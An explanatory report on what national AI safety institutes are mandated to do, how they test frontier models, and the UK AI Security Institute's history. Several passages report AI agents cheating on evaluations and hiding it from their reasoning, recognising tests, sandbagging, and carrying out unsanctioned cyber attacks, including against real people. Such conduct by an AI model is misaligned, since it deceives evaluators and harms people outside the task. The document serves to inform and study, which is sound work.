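# What national AI safety institutes are mandated to do

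## What an AI safety institute is and what gives it a mandate

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that assesses advanced AI models. Its specialists test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and how well the developer's safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Most of these bodies have no power over the companies whose models they test. Not all of them are called safety institutes. Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the United States has a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In the European Union, a unit of the AI Office, which is also a regulator, does the same work.

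The first two institutes were announced within days of each other. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, as his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). On 1 November, the opening day of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American institute and promised a formal partnership with the British one, as Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters. On 2 November the British institute took over the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government unit a few months old. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the institute's functions and scope the same day.

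The case for a state body rested on the lack of independent checks on AI systems. The UK government wrote that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most evaluations took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that governments keep secret. For example, an evaluator judging whether a model gives useful help with a weapon has to know what useful help would look like.

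### The first wave

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counts seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" because Britain's preparations for the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all three.

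All three institutes were part of government and built their staff around technical experts. Their mandates covered the safety of advanced AI, while ministries and sector agencies handled the rest of AI policy. They focused on safety evaluations, but also worked on research, standards and international cooperation. None could regulate, and Araujo and colleagues left the EU's AI Office out of the group because it enforces the EU's AI Act.

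AI safety institutes differ considerably in their resources and the work they do. In autumn 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Japan's institute had announced that it would not do its own research and development.

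Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory powers helped the institutes by keeping them nimble and out of political fights, though they were writing when the institutes were barely a year old. One drawback was already visible, which is that an institute without these powers can test only what companies choose to show it. Journalists reported in 2024 that some companies had failed to cooperate with the British institute, though the institute denied this.

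### The four tasks

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced the American institute in *At the Direction of President Biden*. The department wanted the institute to help create standards for testing AI models and for keeping them safe and secure. It also asked for standards on authenticating content made by AI, and for test facilities in which researchers could study emerging risks. These tasks recur, in different combinations, in the mandates of later bodies.

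A safety or security standard is a published specification that many organisations can follow in the same way. It can cover how to run a test, what to measure, or how to prevent theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means identifying good practice and writing it down as a guideline, from setting one, which means turning that guideline into an actionable and often enforceable rule. Most institutes only develop standards. For example, the American institute's 2024 draft on misuse of powerful models covers the kinds of attacker to plan for, how to define a threshold of risk, and measures against model theft.

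Testing means evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. The UK government listed four areas for its institute's early evaluations:

- capabilities that help people do harm, such as aid with cybercrime or with biological and chemical science;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and of its protection against intruders;
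- loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

Studying emerging risks is a separate task because evaluators may not know what to look for, or may test for it poorly. The British founding paper acknowledges that evaluations may have fundamental limits. One problem it names is the "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. The remedy proposed in 2023 was research into better tests and into ways of building safer systems. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, which a fixed set of tests could not do alone.

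Content authentication means establishing where a text, image, sound or video came from and whether AI made or altered it. Unlike the other three tasks, it concerns files in circulation, regardless of how dangerous the model behind them is. The American mandate of 2023 included it, while the British mandate covered only evaluation, research and the exchange of information.

### "Safety" and "security"

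The British institute's founding paper used "AI safety" to mean understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical and economic harms. It used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from malicious actors who would disrupt them, damage them or steal from them. By these definitions, biased advice from a chatbot is a safety problem, while the theft of a model's weights is a security problem.

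Later texts use "security" differently, to mean protecting the public from people who use a model to do harm. After the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a minister told the UK Parliament that its team was working on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which would have counted as safety matters in 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had included bias and misinformation in the institute's work at its launch, but the minister's examples did not include either.

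An institute's name is a poor guide to the harms its staff study. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In a March 2026 presentation, when the institute was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST (2026) listed the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries among the centre's focus areas, which is close to the British definition of 2023. But the list also included tracking competition with China and supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, which are well outside the safety-only remit of the first wave of institutes.

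### Voluntary standards and binding rules

A company can ignore a voluntary standard without breaking the law, but if it ignores a binding rule it may face a fine or an order to take a product off the market. In *Artificial intelligence*, NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary and says it supports international standards that are "voluntary and market-driven".

A voluntary standard can become binding on the people a law or contract covers if that law or contract refers to it. The EU has used an approach that is only partly voluntary. Araujo and colleagues explain that a developer who follows a code of practice under the AI Act is presumed to comply with the law, while one who doesn't must prove compliance by other, more burdensome means. Standards can also spread without compulsion, as when Japan harmonised its AI guidelines for business with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary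 American document from NIST.

### What gives a mandate its force

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a government or legislature has given a body in writing. A statutory mandate is set out in an act of the legislature, and only a new act can remove it. A policy mandate rests on an executive order, ministerial statement, strategy or budget decision, and the executive can change it. Agreements with companies can supplement either kind and often provide access that the mandate does not.

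| Instrument | What it can compel | What it cannot compel | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of a legislature | Duties for officials and companies, with penalties, where the text provides for them | Anything the text leaves out | The legislature, by a new act |
| Executive order | Work by agencies under the president; duties for companies only where an existing act gives the president that power | New duties for companies with no act behind them | The president or a successor |
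| Ministerial statement or strategy | Work by the minister's own officials | Any action by a company | The minister or a successor |
| Budget line | Use of the money for its stated purpose | Access to a model | Whoever approves the next budget |
| Agreement with a company | What the company has bound itself to do, if the terms are enforceable | Anything from a company that did not sign | The parties, on the agreement's terms |

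A statute can make an institute hard to abolish without giving it power over developers. A legislature could list an institute's tasks in law but give it no right to examine models, and the institute would then depend on developers' goodwill. The EU's AI Office has both a statute and powers over companies. Variengien and Martinet (2024) point out in *AI Safety Institutes* that it can request information from developers and apply sanctions, and that it has legal guarantees of access to models that other jurisdictions do not always offer.

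The two founding mandates of 2023 came from government policy. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in the week of the summit, and NIST (2023) described the new institute as part of its response to that order. The technology secretary presented the British paper to Parliament, but as a command paper, which informs Parliament of a government's plans and makes no law.

Governments can easily reassign mandates of this kind. In July 2026 UK ministers announced, in *AI to power change at the heart of government*, that responsibility for the AI Security Institute would pass to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The institute's official page now places it in the Cabinet Office. The change required a government decision but no act of Parliament. Its funding is also conditional. In 2023 the government promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding each year until the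 end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

Safety institutes first relied on companies' promises for access to models. Leading companies had pledged to give the British taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government committed only to "seek" the same for the institute. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Governments still use such agreements. In the White House accord of September 2026, technology executives agreed to establish voluntary standards and work with independent auditors, according to the Hindustan Times report *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

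### Early objections

Critics of the first wave worried about duplication, a narrow idea of safety and closeness to industry. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already write technical standards, so a new institute might repeat their work or make it unclear who is responsible for it. Araujo and colleagues reply that those bodies are slow, that institutes can lend them expertise, and that some overlap gives society an extra line of defence. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers can game tests, that tests cover bias and fairness poorly, and that examining a model on its own reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a school. Araujo and colleagues respond less convincingly here, saying that institutes cannot do everything at once and should publish their order of priorities, which would explain the omissions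 without filling them. Critics also feared regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it watches, and a loss of appetite for real regulation once voluntary testing exists. Araujo and colleagues recommend transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies, though they concede that a single agency with both the expertise and the powers might write better rules. Even with regulation left to others, an institute that needs a company's consent to test its next model has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This difficulty persists in the United States, where NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research.

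### Five questions to ask of any institute

Titles and mission statements make the institutes look more alike than they are. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who gave the mandate, and in what instrument? The answer determines who can rewrite it, and how fast.
2. Which risks does it cover? One mandate may run from bias to loss of control, another may stop at weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.
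3. How does the body get access to models? A right in law differs from a company's permission, and the depth of access matters as much as its source. Variengien and Martinet distinguish black-box access, in which testers send prompts and read the answers, from white-box access, in which they can examine the model's internals. They also ask whether testers see the model before or after the tuning that shapes its behaviour.
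4. What must happen after a finding? In the British design of 2023 nothing had to. The institute would not declare any system "safe", its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and it held no responsibility for decisions to release a model.
5. What must the body publish? Results can contain trade secrets or instructions useful to an attacker, so some secrecy is reasonable. The British founding paper left the matter to judgement, with a promise to share findings where the institute could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Under a rule that loose, outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished result was dangerous or merely awkward.

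## How institutes test a model for emerging risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Institutes start testing one by choosing which harms to look for, because none has the staff to look for everything. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to settle first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA then recommends running light tests and going deeper only where those turn something up. The UK institute has tested models since November 2023 in fields that matter to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

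Testers then turn the harm into a threat scenario by deciding who the attacker is, what that person already has, and what the model would have to do. In a cyber scenario, for instance, the attacker might already have a way into a small company's network and want to copy data from a protected database. Some evaluators write down a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to harm. Others run public benchmarks, or shared sets of tasks, without one. Institutes from ten jurisdictions discussed evaluation practices in December 2025 but left open whether evaluations should use risk models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A minister will struggle to use a score without a risk model, since nothing connects the score to a harm.

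### Capability and safeguards

Testers need different versions of a model to test its capabilities and its safeguards. Capability testers ask for a version with weaker safeguards, because they can't measure the model's knowledge of a pathogen if it refuses every question about it. Safeguard testers measure how much effort it takes to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse, so they need the version customers will use, with every filter running.

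A model can seem safe only because it lacks the ability to complete a harmful task. In July 2025 nine institutes published a joint test of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Canadian testers hid a malicious instruction in a harmless task, both models seemed to resist it better in Farsi than in English. The models were worse at operating their tools in Farsi, so they often failed to finish the harmful action. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

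Institutes also study what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, since its skill at hacking doesn't show whether it will hack uninvited. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Access

Testers' access to a model limits what they can find. Black-box access, through the public interface, may be enough for a minor update to a model they already know. A large jump in capability calls for a level of access between black-box and white-box, such as a version with some safeguards switched off, along with information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

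The UK AI Security Institute runs its cyber tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). These conditions carry risks. During a routine test in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since changed its security arrangements.

### Tasks and elicitation

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions with known answers. They measure what a model knows, but not whether it could carry out a plan. To test that, evaluators set the model up as an agent with a goal and a set of tools. The agent acts, reads the result and chooses its next action, in a loop. The usual cybersecurity task is "capture the flag", in which the agent must find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a target system. Each of these tasks tests a narrow skill. A cyber range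 is a larger exercise in which the agent must complete a sequence of many steps across several machines in a simulated network.

A faulty task can make a model look weaker than it is. In the cyber part of the joint exercise, the instructions for one task named the wrong file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues also searched the records of failed attempts for signs of faults in the test machines, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a stronger model would probably have found, but the published success rates may be too low.

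Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Evaluators vary the instructions, the tools and the amount of computing the model may use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). How far they go depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a customer-service system wants to know how it performs in ordinary use, so the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends tests that match the setting and reflect real users. A test for misuse has to aim for the model's best performance, because a determined attacker will try to get the most out of the model.

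The token budget matters more for some models than for others. In the joint exercise, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no additional successes. One of the two models got stuck restating the same plan in 55% of its attempts. Newer models make better use of extra tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports budgets of up to 100 million tokens on the institute's cyber ranges, and the institute thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. It still limits its standard set of shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this cap understates what the models can do. Evaluators who fail to find a dangerous ability therefore cannot be sure that it is absent, because they may have stopped the test too early.

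### Scores and human baselines

A program can score a capture-the-flag task by checking whether the agent submitted the right string, but safe behavior is harder to judge. Institutes often use a second model, known as a judge, to assess it because people are slow and expensive. In the joint exercise, one judge model disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. For example, judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The annotators themselves could not always agree on whether an agent does harm by sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

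Models also give different results on different attempts. On Intercode, a set of 79 tasks that was one of the two cyber benchmarks in the exercise, one model solved 49% of the tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and the other model did so for 57%. A single run would have recorded each of those tasks as solved or unsolved more or less by chance. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and hardly fell over the next five.

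Evaluators interpret a model's score by comparing it with what people can do. The UK AI Security Institute estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its standard cyber set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, reached 80% on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

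The evidence for these comparisons is limited, despite the precise figures. The institute timed real experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions. Two models released in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of those six even under the token cap, so the task set is now too easy to measure the limits of their ability.

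### Reports

An institute's findings go to readers with different needs. To repair a safeguard, a developer needs to know exactly how it failed, and the British institute does this kind of work with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements. Government departments need to know what to prepare for. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre turns findings about cyber capability into advice for businesses.

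Publication is more contentious. The institutes agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. But publishing them can help attackers, and it lets developers train on the tasks, which spoils them for later use. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material, such as chemical, biological and cyber datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* notes that developers, government agencies and independent researchers disclose different things because their interests differ. The Canadian compromise is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to repeat the tests that matter most.

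### A worked example: "The Last Ones"

The British institute built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company's network. An agent that already has access to the network must move across several machines and take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as having 32 steps in nine milestones, with credit for partial progress. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

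Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, each limited to 100 million tokens, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May the institute reported that a newer version of the model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
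|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small number of trials. For an observed proportion p in n independent runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

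(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 0.11 to 0.60. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with so few runs. If a model failed all ten, the formula would give an interval of zero width, which would wrongly rule out any chance of success. A model with a true success rate of 25% would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

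Ten runs can be enough to show that a model is able to do something. One complete attack would have shown that Mythos Preview could finish the range, and it completed three. But ten runs are too few to measure precisely how often it succeeds, or to rank models whose results are close. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in twenty runs at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. Better evidence that the newer version is stronger comes from another range, "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did.

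The institute learns more from counting the steps a model completes than from counting complete attacks, because each run then yields a number from 0 to 32 instead of a yes or no. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, half the attack, though it never completed a full one.

A low success rate is also less reassuring if an attacker can try again. If the true rate is 30% and attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. At 11%, the bottom of the interval, at least one would still succeed about 44% of the time.

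None of these calculations accounts for the differences between the range and a real company. The range has no defenders to notice an intrusion and respond, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. More runs on the same range would narrow the interval but would not show how the model performs against active defenses. The institute plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

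Failures on a simulated target also need careful interpretation. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure there provided little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

### Models that cheat

An agent can reach the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a tool that the US centre, then called CAISI, built to search the transcripts of its past tests for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, NIST found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task with a solution it had found online, and one case for OpenAI's o3. It found none for the other nine models in the comparison. Agents are more prone to this than chatbots because they can run code and often have internet access, which gives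 them many unintended ways to satisfy a scoring program.

The UK AI Security Institute later found this behaviour to be common. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an agent taking a shortcut to its goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. All five models analysed, from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute used another model to look for these attempts and treats its figures as lower bounds, since that model may have missed some.

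More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. The institute infers that the rate of cheating depends largely on how a developer trains a model, which would mean that developers can reduce it.

Asking a model about its attempt afterwards is not a reliable way to detect cheating. When the institute did this, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, often did not mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Limited access also restricts what a tester can learn. The institute had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

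Staff at the UK AI Security Institute also read transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the figures. This is a reasonable assurance for "The Last Ones", though it cannot cover cheating that nobody noticed. Reading transcripts by hand is also slow, and the institute warns that pressure to test models quickly before release may leave evaluators without enough time for it.

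### Models that notice the test

A test is meant to predict how a model will behave in use, and it does so less reliably if the model can tell it is being tested. In the English-language part of the joint exercise, testers saw at least two cases for one model and five for the other in which an agent appeared to know it was in a simulation. One agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The agent may have behaved worse than it would have in a real setting because it thought the harm was pretend.

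Evaluators worry more about the opposite error. A model that recognises a test might behave well while the test lasts, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. The British institute has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It has also examined how much an agent can learn about its surroundings. In April 2026 it reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. The experiment shows that an agent has enough clues to change its behaviour to suit the institute, even where testers have tried to remove them, but not that any model has done so.

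Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools as a partial remedy. Many of the tools in their exercise were imitations of real ones, and sometimes poor ones. For instance, a mock search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub rejected search terms that work on the actual site. However, tests that use real systems can cause damage outside the test.

### The international network

Institutes that test the same model in different ways can reach different results without knowing why. Governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco that November. The network's members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

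The network's joint exercises have served more to test evaluation methods than to inspect particular models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led after a first pilot, on whether safeguards hold in different languages. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with public weights, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

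Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, including in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, though results stayed within about 10–15% of those in English. Safeguards were strongest on intellectual property and weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would open with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. Checking only for a warning would have missed this. Most results came from a single run in each language, with few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

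The network's third exercise, whose results it published in July 2025, tested agents and was its largest up to then. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction, and others were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely.

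The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The best result in any language was about 57%. These rates are well below those for conversation in the previous exercise, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. An agent could fail without doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or mishandling its tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended in that kind of breakdown. The testers concluded that a separate rate for each type of scenario would be more informative than a single total.

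Britain led the cybersecurity part. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's performance but did not affect the other's. Because the exercise covered only two models and the uncertainty intervals were wide even after ten attempts per task, it is better evidence that settings need checking for each model than that any particular setting is harmless.

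When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met again in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The narrower purpose may have made cooperation easier, because governments that disagree about which AI risks matter can still agree on how to run a test. But the network's joint work now gives members less guidance on which risks to test for.

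In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that members had agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they start, report how uncertain their results are, check the quality of their tests and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. In July members met in Seoul and completed the network's first best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026). It is written for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It builds on draft American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and follows the steps of an evaluation in order, from choosing an objective and benchmark, through using comparable settings and eliciting the model's capabilities, to recording the results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that it covers automated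 evaluations, in which software scores each answer without direct human judgement. Members plan to cover agents next, where problems with cheating and realism are most severe.

The network cannot require a member to adopt this guidance, test a particular model or share what it finds. Members choose which work to join. The 2025 report on agents does not list the United States among the participants, although the cybersecurity testers used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built. In February 2026 NIST wrote that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

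The institutes also withheld which model achieved which score in the joint exercises, because the exercises were meant to improve the tests. Findings about named models have come from smaller partnerships. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026, the two institutes reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had weaker cyber capabilities than the leading closed American models.

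## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began as part of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. The taskforce's job was to make advanced AI safer, find new uses for AI in the public sector and build the country's own AI capabilities. Only the safety work went to the institute that November. The rest stayed with officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. This separated the people who test models from those who promote their use, although both groups still worked for the same department.

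### The founding paper of 2023

The institute's mandate comes from *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a UK government policy paper of November 2023. The paper gave the institute three initial functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between developers, governments, researchers and the public. The institute was free to adjust its activities within its mission. It could examine open-source models, and even narrow systems built for a single task if their potential for harm was high.

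The third function concerns sharing information. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers can tell one another, so ministers suggested that the institute could act as a trusted go-between. They also thought it might help set up a way for companies to disclose information about their systems to public safety bodies. All of this was voluntary, and three years later *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British safeguards.

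The founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute's evidence would inform rules that others wrote. Ministers wanted companies to act on its findings where governments identified a risk, and said they were developing processes for this, but they gave nobody the power to require it.

### The renaming of February 2025

The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Ten days later Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change to Parliament in a written statement entitled "AI Security Institute". He gave priority to national security and protecting citizens from crime. The priority risks were now chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the government said the institute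 would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute's early testing priorities had included bias, and ministers had proposed research on finding it in training data. Freedom of speech had never been part of the remit. The closest topics in the founding paper were disinformation campaigns and effects on democracy. Ministers probably ruled out work on speech to reassure people who feared that a state institute would police what chatbots may say.

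Kyle kept the older concern about loss of control, although the new name suggests a focus on hostile people. In the text republished in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and told MPs that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He also promised the institute would test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

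The AI Security Institute also continued some research on AI's social effects. In December 2025, for example, it reported that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support, a topic that does not fit easily under national security or crime.

### The move of July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon dissolved the science department. Angela Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, set out the changes on his behalf in a written ministerial statement on 21 July (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). According to *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet the UK government published the next day, the Cabinet Office took over the institute, AI strategy and the spread of AI through the public sector. Science and innovation went to the business department, and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department.

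Official texts name either the Cabinet Office or the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet as the institute's new home. The two descriptions are compatible because the new office includes 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. It also contains an AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to the taskforce of 2023. The new taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services, and the UK government appointed Lord Vallance to chair it.

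The institute's tasks did not change. Ministers assigned it no new work in the fact sheet, and its stated mission is still to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, as it was early in 2026. At the end of November, the footer of its website still described it as part of the science department.

The move complicated scrutiny because the Business and Trade Committee, the Commons committee that has taken the closest interest in the institute, oversees the business department, which does not run the institute. On 7 September 2026 the committee wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to press for an urgent meeting (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). MPs had asked for one in July and heard nothing definite until the week of the letter.

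The prime minister later gave the institute new tasks by announcement, which he could do because no statute defines its job. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. In 2023 ministers had spoken only of helping to standardise how people evaluate models. The proposed agreement would go much further, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse.

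### How the institute gets models

No law entitles the institute to see a model, so it depends on developers' consent. This arrangement has sometimes given it deep access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and internal security information. It said the researchers had also tried to get round early versions of its safeguards, and that it had changed its defences in response. Early access matters because faults are easiest to fix before a model is released, though an institute can still find them afterwards.

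OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that both companies described their voluntary work with the British and American institutes on 6 October 2025. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system before Parliament. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, he said that developers including Google DeepMind already gave the institute recent core frontier models before release, but accepted that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach.

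In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that it published findings six days after the announcement. In the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April, ministers cited the institute's tests as evidence that companies had to change how they responded to cyber threats.

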